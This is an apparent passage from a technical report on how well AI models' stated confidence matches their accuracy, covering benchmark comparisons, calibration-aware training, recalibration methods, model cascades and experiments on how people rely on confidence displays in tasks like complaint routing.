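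Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison is the most useful for a company that sorts texts. It covers 18 classification tasks, such as recognising emotions, misinformation and politeness, with up to 500 texts each. The table gives medians over the 15 tasks in the paper's main results. Jev returns its scores with each label, while all the other scores are stated confidence.

| Model | Expected calibration error | Share of cases with confidence of 0.9 or more | Accuracy in those cases |
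|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 25.9% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19.2% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 9.5% | 94.2% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 37.6% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86.2% | 63.7% |

If a company automated every case with a confidence of at least 0.9, it would get about 5% of the automated cases wrong with Fable 5.1 and 36% with Luna. With Fable, however, four fifths of all cases would go to review. The exact ranking of the models is less certain than these differences. When Ibrahim and Zaki used bins with equal numbers of cases, Sonnet 5 fell slightly behind Jev, while Opus 5 stayed ahead.

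GPT-6 models are still overconfident. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol 9,852 yes/no questions about whether a text contained a particular kind of error, such as a false fact or a contradiction. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points. It stated a confidence of 0.9 or more for 88% of its decisions, which included 69% of its errors. If a clerk saw all those decisions labelled "high", most of the model's mistakes would carry that label. Four of the five decision models in the same test were only mildly overconfident, by 4 to 12 points.

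Some of this apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the test's answer key, which cause confident correct answers to be marked wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had a person recheck a sample of the answers that Jev or GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got wrong. In one factuality test, both models had been marked wrong on 26 of the rechecked items, and for 24 of those the evidence did not support the official label.

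Discrimination varies as much as calibration does. In the same study, the stated confidence of GPT-6 Astra separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.91 on three tests. Liu and colleagues measured averages of only 0.67 to 0.73 for their decision models. These figures come from different tasks, so they don't show which source is better. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared several sources in one model, Qwen3-32B, on four datasets that included product matches and question topics:

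| Source of the score | AUC | Expected calibration error | Cost relative to the label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, weighted by the probability of each digit | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Confidence stated for the two likeliest labels | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
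| Average stated confidence over four answers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |

The easiest improvement is to ask for the two most likely labels, with a confidence for each. Weighting by digit hardly changes the AUC, but it increases the number of distinct confidence values on the film reviews from eight to 630, which gives a company far more thresholds to choose from.

Agreement between repeated answers ranks last here but does well on other tasks. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) had a small model answer school mathematics problems ten times each. Disagreement among the answers detected its mistakes with an AUC of 0.87, against 0.65 for token probabilities. Agreement probably works better on mathematics because wrong calculations can give many different numbers, whereas a model that misreads a complaint can choose the same wrong queue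 every time. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also reports that, on open questions, agreement and token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than confidence expressed in words does. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three sources of confidence on 50 difficult science questions and found none reliable enough to use alone in deciding when a model should abstain.

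The reliability of a model's stated confidence also depends on how hard the task is. Across the six question sets of Michael and colleagues, 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident on logic puzzles and underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages. On the hardest lifespan predictions, which had to be correct to within a year, they stated 34% confidence and had about a 10% chance of being right. People show the same "hard-easy effect". One explanation is that accuracy falls faster than confidence as a task gets harder. This is a problem for routing, because the scores are then least trustworthy on the cases that most need review.

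Nobody can reliably predict where a model will be badly calibrated. In Liu and colleagues' data, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, and the choice of model only 15%. Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev to be badly calibrated on features of Indian English dialect, but its calibration error there was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models in their main comparison. On recognising empathy in conversations, Jev gave 78% of the cases a confidence of at least 0.9 but got only 38% of those right, about the same as its accuracy over the whole task.

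Newer models do not necessarily state their confidence more reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and measured their Brier scores, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models, scored 0.367. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have scored 0.188.

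### What training does to confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it further to be useful, a stage called post-training. For reasoning models this usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets 0 however confident the model was.

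Damani and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.50, so it was useless for choosing which answers to check. On six other datasets, training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

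They then changed the reward by subtracting a penalty based on the Brier score. If q is the stated confidence, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 100% earns an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.40. Stating 70% earns 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49, the most this answer can earn on average. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the model earns the most by stating p, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would not encourage this, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would get a perfect score.

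With the new reward, accuracy stayed at 62% and the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered the error only to 0.34. On the six other datasets, the newly trained model's error was 0.21, less than half the ordinary model's but still too large for a threshold like 0.87 to mean much.

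*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained with the new reward still mostly give the same few confidence values, whether their answers are right or wrong. The paper attributes this to models producing their confidence as text, and instead trains a continuous score directly.

It is mostly unknown whether the leading developers reward honest confidence in training. TypeSafe calls its method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published it. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that the Claude models' good results may come from post-training that rewards accurate self-assessment, but the models might also be stronger classifiers and so have less uncertainty to misstate.

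### Recalibration step by step

A company that buys a model can't change its training, but it can recalibrate the model's confidence scores. Recalibration is most promising when right answers already tend to score higher than wrong ones and the scores are just too extreme. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found this pattern on classification tasks, where language models' output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well but were poorly calibrated.

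The company first collects complaints the model was not trained on and determines the right queue for each. It uses some of them to fit a correction and the rest to test it.

The simplest correction is binning. The company groups the labelled complaints into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of complaints in its bin that the sorter classified correctly. If the sorter was right on 246 of 300 complaints with scores above 0.90, every new complaint in that range gets 0.82. Binning makes no assumption about the shape of the error, but each bin needs enough labelled complaints, and all the complaints in a bin get the same score.

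Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve instead. Suppose a sorter chooses only between billing and delivery and computes a single logit z, which is positive when billing is more likely. Its probability for billing is 1 / (1 + e^−z). Platt scaling replaces z with az + b and chooses the a and b that best fit the labelled cases. Because b shifts every logit, it can change which label the sorter chooses. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a complaint's logit of 0.8 becomes −0.1, and the complaint moves from billing to delivery.

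Temperature scaling drops b and divides the logit by a single number T, the temperature. A logit of 3 gives billing a probability of 95%. Dividing that logit by a temperature of 2 gives 1.5, which lowers the probability to 82%. The label is still billing, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the logit's sign. But if the threshold for automatic routing is 87%, the complaint now goes to a clerk.

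With more than two queues, the same T divides all the logits before softmax. In the first example in this section, with logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence for billing from 0.92 to 0.67, but billing is still the most likely queue.

The company chooses the T that makes the known right answers most probable. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) gives the usual criterion, which is to minimise the sum, over the labelled cases, of the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right label. Suppose that 100 labelled complaints all have a logit of 3 for billing and 82 of them belong in billing. The average negative logarithm is 0.59 at T = 1, 0.47 at T = 2 and 0.52 at T = 4, so 2 is the best of the three. A temperature below 1 makes the scores more extreme and corrects underconfidence.

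Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that temperature scaling, the simplest of the methods they compared, was often also the most effective. It can be applied to stated confidence too, by converting each percentage to a logit, so that 95% becomes 2.94. A stated 100% has an infinite logit, so it needs a cap. If a model's stated confidence takes only eight values, binning is more natural, with one bin for each value.

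A temperature that improves a model's probabilities on one task can make them worse on another. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature for Jev on each of three tests and got 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45. The first makes the scores more extreme, and the other two make them more moderate. On new cases from the same tests, the fitted temperatures improved the probabilities on one test and made them worse on two. Li and colleagues attribute the worse results to the small number of labelled cases used for fitting.

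### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration cannot make confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones if they didn't before. If a company recalibrated Jev's scores for recognising empathy, the high scores would drop to about 0.38, which would match how often those answers are right. All those cases would then go to a person, which is better than automating them because they scored 0.9. But the company would have paid for a system whose scores don't show which answers it can rely on.

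The correction also becomes less reliable as incoming cases diverge from the past cases it was based on, a change called drift. Suppose 80% of the complaints with a recalibrated score of 0.82 are web forms, of which the sorter gets 90% right, and 20% are scanned letters, of which it gets 50% right. Its accuracy for the whole group is then 82%, which matches the score. If the share of letters in this group doubles to 40%, accuracy drops to 74%, even though the sorter has not changed and no individual score looks unusual.

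Damani and colleagues measured this effect in an extreme case, where the tasks themselves changed. They trained a separate model to predict whether each answer was right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.24 on six other datasets. The error of a simpler predictor, which read the first model's internal values, rose from 0.10 to 0.38.

A company needs fresh labelled cases to detect this kind of failure. With a monthly random sample of 200 complaints from the group in the example, it could measure accuracy for that group to within about five percentage points, enough to reveal a drop from 82% to 74% in most months. The company should also repeat the check when the provider updates the model, because the same confidence score may correspond to a different accuracy in the new version.

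### Passing cases from a cheap model to a stronger one

An uncertain case can go to another model instead of a clerk. In a cascade, a cheap model keeps the cases with high confidence and passes the others to a stronger, more expensive one. Calibration matters less here than discrimination, because the company can set the threshold by trial on labelled cases.

Passing a case on helps only if the cheap model is wrong and the strong one is right, so the score has to predict more than the cheap model's errors. Pishehvar and colleagues tested both predictions on the mathematics problems, using a small and a large version of Google's open model Gemma. Disagreement among the small model's answers predicted its errors with an AUC of 0.87, but whether the large model would correct them with an AUC of only 0.73. On the hardest problems both models fail, so the money spent on the large model is wasted.

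Even so, the cascade was more accurate than either model alone. The small model by itself was right on 37% of the problems and the large one on 48%. When the small model passed the 56% of problems with the most disagreement to the large one, accuracy was 53%, because the small model correctly answered some of the remaining problems that the large one would have got wrong.

But the repeated answers made this cascade too expensive. If one answer from the small model costs 1 and one from the large model costs c, a cascade that takes k small-model answers per problem and passes a share r of the problems to the large model costs k + rc per problem. That is cheaper than always using the large model only if c > k / (1 − r). With k = 10 and r = 0.56, the large model would have to cost at least 23 times as much as the small one, but judging by size, it costs about 12 times as much. With five answers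 instead of ten, the errors were just as easy to detect and the cascade became slightly cheaper than always using the large model.

Pishehvar and colleagues also recommend checking whether a simpler rule would do as well. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, disagreement had an AUC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another, but a rule that only counted digits and operations did equally well without using any model. A complaints office could make the same check by comparing the confidence score with the rule "pass on all long letters".

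Decision models avoid the cost of repeated answers. Li and colleagues used Jev to judge which of two AI-written responses was better and sent uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. With a threshold fixed in advance, this cascade sent 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. In a later test on two new, harder sets, where Jev alone was 14 points worse than GPT-6, the cascade sent on 74% of the pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the fee. Jev kept fewer cases when it was less competent, as a model with a useful confidence score should.

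The results on ordinary classification are similar. Ibrahim and Zaki found that a cascade with Jev as the first stage and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second had a median accuracy of 67.4%, at 56% of the cost of using Gemini alone, which had a median accuracy of 67.8%. With the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second stage, the cascade was more accurate than Haiku alone (63.9% against 62.2%) because the two models made different mistakes.

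Cascades fail when the first model is confidently wrong, because those errors never reach the second model. Li and colleagues tested pairs of responses in which the worse one was written in a more elaborate style. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, 7.9% of its verdicts on these pairs were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better response was the more elaborate one. In Liu and colleagues' study, cascades made up only of decision models beat the best single decision model by 1.9 to 3.3 points at detecting false or unsupported statements. They gained nothing at detecting contradictions and 0.7 points at detecting violated instructions, where the models' confidence was also less reliable.

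The company therefore needs to test the threshold on its own cases, and a small test can give a misleading result. Li and colleagues estimated that a company with about 100 labelled cases that picked the threshold that looked best on them would have a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6. Using a cautious lower estimate of the cascade's accuracy reduced the risk to about 5%, but passed more cases to the expensive model.

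## Experiments with accurate and misleading confidence

When an uncertain complaint goes to a clerk, the company can show the clerk the suggested queue and the system's confidence in it. This helps only if the clerk relies more on high-confidence suggestions than on low-confidence ones, and if doing so produces more right answers. Most experiments have found that people do rely more on high-confidence suggestions. It is much less certain that their answers improve, because that depends on whether the scores are accurate and on what information the person has that the system lacks.

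### Selective reliance without better answers

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to guess whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants saw eight attributes of each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with the share of people with each attribute who earned more than 50,000 dollars. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw information from an AI, and chose between their own answer and the AI's. A right final answer earned them 5 cents and a wrong one lost them 2 cents.

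Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten the model is right about similar people. The scores were well calibrated. Each participant judged eight cases from each of five confidence ranges, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so low-confidence cases were as common as high-confidence ones.

Participants who weren't shown the AI's confidence switched to its answer about equally often in every confidence range. Those who were shown it switched more often when it was above 80% and, if anything, less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same when participants had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer. But the final answers were no more accurate with the confidence display than without it.

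The reason is that people and the AI found the same cases difficult. The AI was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%, with the AI more accurate in all five ranges. A participant who rejected a low-confidence answer usually replaced it with a guess that was no better. When the AI was confident, the participant had often already chosen the same answer, so there was little to correct.

A rough calculation suggests the benefit could be small. If people accept right and wrong advice equally often within a given range, switching 20 percentage points more often closes a fifth of the gap between their accuracy and the AI's. With a gap of 10 points, their accuracy rises by 2 points. The display raised switching mainly in the top two ranges, so the likely gain was closer to 1 point. With 1,440 final answers in each half of the experiment, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3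 points, so the results are consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence would help more if people and the AI made different mistakes. They tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the AI and telling them so. But the AI was still 83% accurate on ordinary test data without marital status, compared with 84% for the full version, so the extra information added little. Confidence scores may be more useful in a complaints office where clerks can read handwriting that the scanner garbled, because a low score then identifies letters that would benefit from a second reading. Clerks don't have this advantage when the letter itself is ambiguous.

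In a second experiment, nine other participants saw, instead of a confidence score, a bar chart of how each attribute had influenced the AI's answer. The chart did not make them more selective about when to rely on the AI, and it did not make their answers more accurate, but nine people are too few to detect a moderate effect.

Switching is an imperfect measure of reliance on a display, because people who are sure of their own answer will keep it whatever the display shows. *Why not both?* (2023) warns that self-confidence can distort analyses based on switching or agreement. Comparing the switching rates of participants with and without the display is safer than interpreting either rate alone, since random assignment should spread self-assured people evenly between the two groups.

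### Confidence beside a track record

Users also learn how often a system has been right. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested whether this or the system's stated confidence matters more. They asked 1,224 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Some participants saw confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and others saw scores between 0.8 and 1. Participants also read that the AI had been right on either 60% or 90% of earlier data. After 20 cases, they learned that it had got either 55% or 95% of them right.

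Everyone then judged the same 20 further cases with the same AI answers, 80% of which were right. The table gives the effects in this second half, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Difference between groups | Belief that the AI's answers were right | Switching to the AI's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence instead of low | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
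| Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy of 95% instead of 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

High confidence made people rate the answers as more likely to be right but did not make them follow those answers more often. Rechkemmer and Yin offer two explanations. People may regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. Participants may also have based their ratings on the confidence score they had just seen, since both used a scale from 0 to 1.

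The result seems to contradict the income experiment, but the two experiments differed in design. In the income experiment, each person saw confidence vary from case to case. In the dating experiment, each person saw only high scores or only low ones, so the scores gave little help in choosing which answers to accept. A clerk whose screen shows "high" beside every complaint has the same problem. This difference is a better explanation than the one Rechkemmer and Yin suggest, that confidence has more influence when it is the only performance information shown. Participants in the income experiment had other performance information, since they learned the right answer after every case and saw the AI's accuracy at the end of their practice. The dating experiment shows that a generally higher level of confidence adds little to a known track record, but people could still notice differences between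 cases.

The track record was very short. If an AI gets 11 of 20 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 34% to 74%. Participants who had seen this record followed the AI less in the second half, even though it was then right 80% of the time, compared with only 63% for their own first answers. A company that introduces a sorter during an unusually bad week could lose its clerks' cooperation for the same reason.

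### Confidence that is ten points too high or too low

Both of those experiments used models trained on real data. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li and colleagues scripted the AI instead, so they could change its confidence while keeping its accuracy the same. Participants judged whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Without help, people were right 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Individual scores were up to 15 points above or below that average.

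The first experiment had 126 participants, 42 in each group. They practised on ten photos, answered questions about their trust in the AI, and then judged 30 more photos. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. Nobody told them which answers were right. The second experiment had another 126 participants and the same design, except that they received help in judging the AI's confidence during practice.

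| Experiment | Average confidence | Adoption | Over-reliance | Under-reliance, broadly counted | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 60% | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| Without help | 70% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| Without help | 80% | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| With help | 60% | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| With help | 70% | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
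| With help | 80% | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

Adoption is how often participants switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that they switched to. Under-reliance is the share of the AI's right answers that they did not switch to. This includes photos for which they had already chosen the right city, so a rate of 73% does not mean that they rejected 73% of the good advice.

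A narrower estimate counts only the photos that the AI got right and participants at first got wrong. If participants were at first right on 65% of the photos that the AI got right, its advice could have corrected them on the other 35%. With the calibrated AI, they switched to its answer on 27% of all the photos it got right, so they missed about 23% of their chances to correct a mistake. By the same calculation, they missed about 24% with the overconfident AI and 52% with the underconfident one.

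Confidence that was ten points too high therefore made people accept more wrong answers, while confidence that was ten points too low made them miss more than twice as many right ones. Either error removed about two fifths of the benefit of having the AI. With calibrated confidence, the AI raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 points to about 77%, higher than they or the AI achieved alone. People and the AI evidently made different mistakes about cities but similar ones about incomes.

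#### Why few people noticed

After the practice photos, participants in the first experiment had to say whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one answered correctly. Random guessing would have produced 14 correct answers in each group. Most thought the confidence was about right.

Participants had almost no information with which to detect the miscalibration. Even someone who knew all the right answers would have seen the overconfident AI get seven of ten photos right when its scores implied eight, a difference far too small to notice. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people don't know the right answers, their reliance on a model depends on how often it agrees with them when they are confident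 in their own answers. Such agreement is a poor test for miscalibration here, since the AI was equally accurate in all three groups.

#### Why a warning did not help

In the second experiment, participants read a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident before they saw the practice photos. After each practice photo they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw the AI's accuracy. This time, 32 of 42 recognised the underconfidence and 31 of 42 the overconfidence. But they had just read the answer and had to tick a box to confirm that they understood it. This shows that most participants remembered and accepted the statement, but gives little evidence that they could have detected the miscalibration themselves.

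The warning about overconfidence reduced over-reliance from 41.3% to 31.6%. But participants also rejected more good advice, and by the narrower estimate the share of missed chances rose from 24% to 44%. The two changes nearly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the warning and 7.2 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The warning about the underconfident AI should have led participants to rely on it more, but adoption rose only from 40.5% to 44.9%, again within chance variation. Trust in its answers was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, down from 5.0 in the first experiment. Trust in the overconfident AI's answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4. The AI was as accurate as before, so participants had treated a fault in its confidence as a fault in its answers. Li and colleagues suggest that participants judged the AI as they would a coworker, in whom overconfidence can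 look like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill.

A general warning is also hard to use because it doesn't show which answers are wrong. A clerk who responds by accepting fewer suggestions will lose good ones along with bad ones. To use the warning well, the clerk would have to correct each score by the right amount and compare the result with their own chance of being right. The wording in this experiment made that harder because its example of overconfidence was an AI that states 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points when the real gap was ten. Someone who applied the example literally would have corrected an average score of 80% to 60%, which is ten points too low instead of ten points too high. This could explain some of the lost reliance on the overconfident AI, but not why people still relied too little on the underconfident one.

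The participants with calibrated confidence received the same kind of feedback and behaved almost exactly like those in the first experiment. This suggests that the lower trust came more from the description "overconfident" or "unconfident" than from the feedback. The comparison is not entirely reliable, because the two experiments recruited participants separately.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies made a system's stated overall accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily lead to better reliance or team performance.

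A company that knows its sorter is overconfident should therefore correct the scores before clerks see them instead of adding a warning. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found over 50 trials that people can also learn to make the correction themselves if they get feedback after every case. But few offices can tell a clerk immediately whether each suggestion was right.

### Helpful and misleading labels in one system

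Fregosi and colleagues expressed confidence with verbal labels instead of percentages. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering each puzzle, participants saw a simulated AI's answer with an Italian phrase describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) on the puzzles classed as calibrated and by 2 points (0 to 4) on those classed as miscalibrated.

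The contrast looks far larger than the one in the city experiment, but it measures something else. Fregosi and colleagues classified each puzzle separately, according to whether the label matched the correctness of the answer:

| AI's answer | Label "high" | Label "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
| Wrong | Miscalibrated | Calibrated |

Of the 20 puzzles, eight had an accurate "high" or "low" label (the calibrated group), seven had a misleading one (the miscalibrated group), and five had the label "medium". Every participant saw all 20, so they all worked with the same mix of accurate and misleading labels rather than with a consistently calibrated or miscalibrated system.

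But calibration cannot be judged on one puzzle, because a well-calibrated system must sometimes be wrong at high confidence and right at low confidence. The imaginary sorter that gets 450 of 500 complaints right at a score of 0.90 and 250 of 500 right at 0.50 is perfectly calibrated. If it labels these groups "high" and "low", the 50 errors at 0.90 and the 250 right answers at 0.50 would all count as miscalibrated under the table's classification, a total of 300 out of 1,000 results.

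The experiment therefore compares helpful cues with misleading ones. A difference of 18 points might separate a system whose labels are always helpful from one whose labels are always misleading, but real systems differ much less. If the two gains applied to the imaginary sorter, with 70% helpful labels, the average gain would be 14.6 points. For the experiment's mix of "high" and "low" labels, it would be 11.6 points. An improvement of 3 points would still be worthwhile, but it is only a sixth of the 18-point difference.

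The figures on bias confirm that the labels produced the contrast between miscalibrated and calibrated advice. Fregosi and colleagues measure over-reliance by comparing how often participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one with how often they kept it. The ratio was 0.46 for both miscalibrated advice and "high" labels, and 0.14 for both calibrated advice and "low" labels. The figures match because the cases are the same, since a wrong answer counts as miscalibrated if its label is "high" and as calibrated if its label is "low".

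Under-reliance follows the same pattern. When correct advice was labelled "low", participants who had started with a wrong answer rejected the advice about six times as often as they accepted it. When it was labelled "high", they rejected it about half as often as they accepted it. This is good evidence that people follow the label whether or not it is accurate. Participants also rated the advice as more useful when the label was "high" (2.48 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when it was "low" (1.87).

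The puzzles may account for some of the difference. All participants solved them in the same order, and each puzzle always had the same advice and label. The researchers kept wrong answers and misleading labels out of the first three puzzles to avoid early distrust. Fatigue, practice and difficulty could therefore differ between the two groups of puzzles. The confidence intervals are narrow because there were many participants, but they do not account for the small number of puzzles behind each result, which was only seven or eight.

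The rates at which participants accepted wrong advice suggest that this matters. They were 0.14 for "low", 0.07 for "medium" and 0.46 for "high". If the labels alone determined these rates, the "medium" figure should lie between the other two. Participants may have found the wrong answers in the "medium" group easier to recognise. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend random order and probabilistic calibration in future studies.

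The AI's accuracy also limits how far the gains generalize to other systems. It was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study solved about 26% by themselves. Someone who accepted every answer would have gained about 24 points, more than the average gain even on the puzzles with helpful labels. Doubting the AI was therefore usually a worse mistake than trusting it. In an office where clerks are more accurate than the sorter, accepting too much would be the worse mistake.

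#### Comparing two whole systems

In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues tested the value of calibration with 130 people who checked an AI's labels on pictures of cats and dogs. Participants had 15 seconds for each page of 15 pictures, on which the AI had made three mistakes on average. A green border meant the AI's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower. One group used an AI that was highly confident whether it was right or wrong. The other group used one whose confidence followed its accuracy more closely.

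In a companion study, *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, people with the better-calibrated AI did better at the task. They also mentioned the colours more often when describing how they had worked. One participant estimated that yellow labels were wrong 95% of the time. People had about a second for each picture, and the borders showed them where to look, which is a form of routing.

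But when an AI is highly confident about everything, nearly all its borders are green, so its bands also do little to separate correct answers from errors. The experiment does not show how much users benefited from correct percentages and how much from a signal that picked out the errors. The signal was probably what helped users check pictures under time pressure. Relabelling every green border "75%" would have improved the uncalibrated AI's calibration without helping anyone find a mistake.

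### After confident errors

The experiments so far kept the accuracy of the confidence scores constant throughout. In practice it can drop for a while, for instance when there is a new form that the sorter handles poorly. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens after such a period. For each of 60 questions, participants saw an AI's answer and confidence, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the result. The questions concerned invented facts, so the confidence score was their only useful guide.

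In normal operation, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only questions of this kind. For a second group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence. For a third group, it answered those five questions correctly with only 10% to 40% confidence. In both of these groups, the last 45 questions were normal again.

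Bets averaged about 7 cents in the undisturbed group and 5 cents in the group with confident errors. After the disturbance, earnings per question were 5.2 cents in the undisturbed group, 4.2 cents in the group with underconfident right answers, and 4.0 cents in the group with confident errors. Bets fell less after the underconfident right answers, which is useful for a company that has to choose between overstating and understating confidence.

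Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. The table gives earnings from question 19 onwards and behaviour after question 40, long after the errors had stopped.

| Confident errors | Earnings (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Right decisions after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | 188 | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 193 | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | 158 | 5.3 | 90% |
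| 7 | 147 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | 118 | 5.8 | 84% |

A single confident error had no statistically clear effect on bets, but five errors reduced them by 1.4 cents. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five confident errors could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the undisturbed group, 90% of the time against 92%, but they still bet 1.5 cents less. At 90% accuracy, each cent bet earns 0.8 cents on average, so this caution cost them about 1.2 cents per question. Similarly, a clerk might correctly believe that a suggestion is right and still spend two minutes checking it.

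Confident errors on one kind of question also lowered bets on another. In a version with trivia and mathematics questions, where only one kind had confident errors, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. By analogy, if the sorter makes confident errors on scanned letters, clerks may also doubt its suggestions for web forms, even if those are as good as before. This is another reason to check calibration separately for each kind of complaint.

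The "calibrated" questions in this experiment were unusual because any score above 55% meant the answer was right and any score below 45% meant it was wrong. The scores had an AUC of about 0.96, higher than GPT-6 Astra's in any of the tests described earlier. The average confidence was about 57%, so the AI was underconfident overall. Participants could learn a nearly perfect rule in the first ten questions, and the confident errors then contradicted it. Users of present models are likely to see confident errors from the first day, so they may never trust the scores as much as these participants did and may have less trust to lose.

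### What short online tasks can and cannot show

The main experiments differed in ways that affect how much anyone could gain from a confidence display:

| Experiment | Cases per person | People's own accuracy | AI's accuracy | Feedback on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 65% | 75% | After every case |
| Rechkemmer and Yin, second half | 20 | 63% | 80% | Only totals from the first half |
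| Li and colleagues, main task | 30 | 65% | 70% | None |
| Fregosi and colleagues | 20 | About 26% | 50% | None |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | 60 | Invented questions | 70% | After every case |

Such experiments can establish cause and effect. Because the AI in the city experiment gave equally accurate advice to randomly assigned groups, its displayed confidence must have caused the differences in reliance. This effect is harder to isolate in workplace studies, where a system's confidence usually changes with the difficulty of its cases. Simulating the AI also lets researchers test a known amount of miscalibration, though a real system's confidence is rarely off by a uniform ten points.

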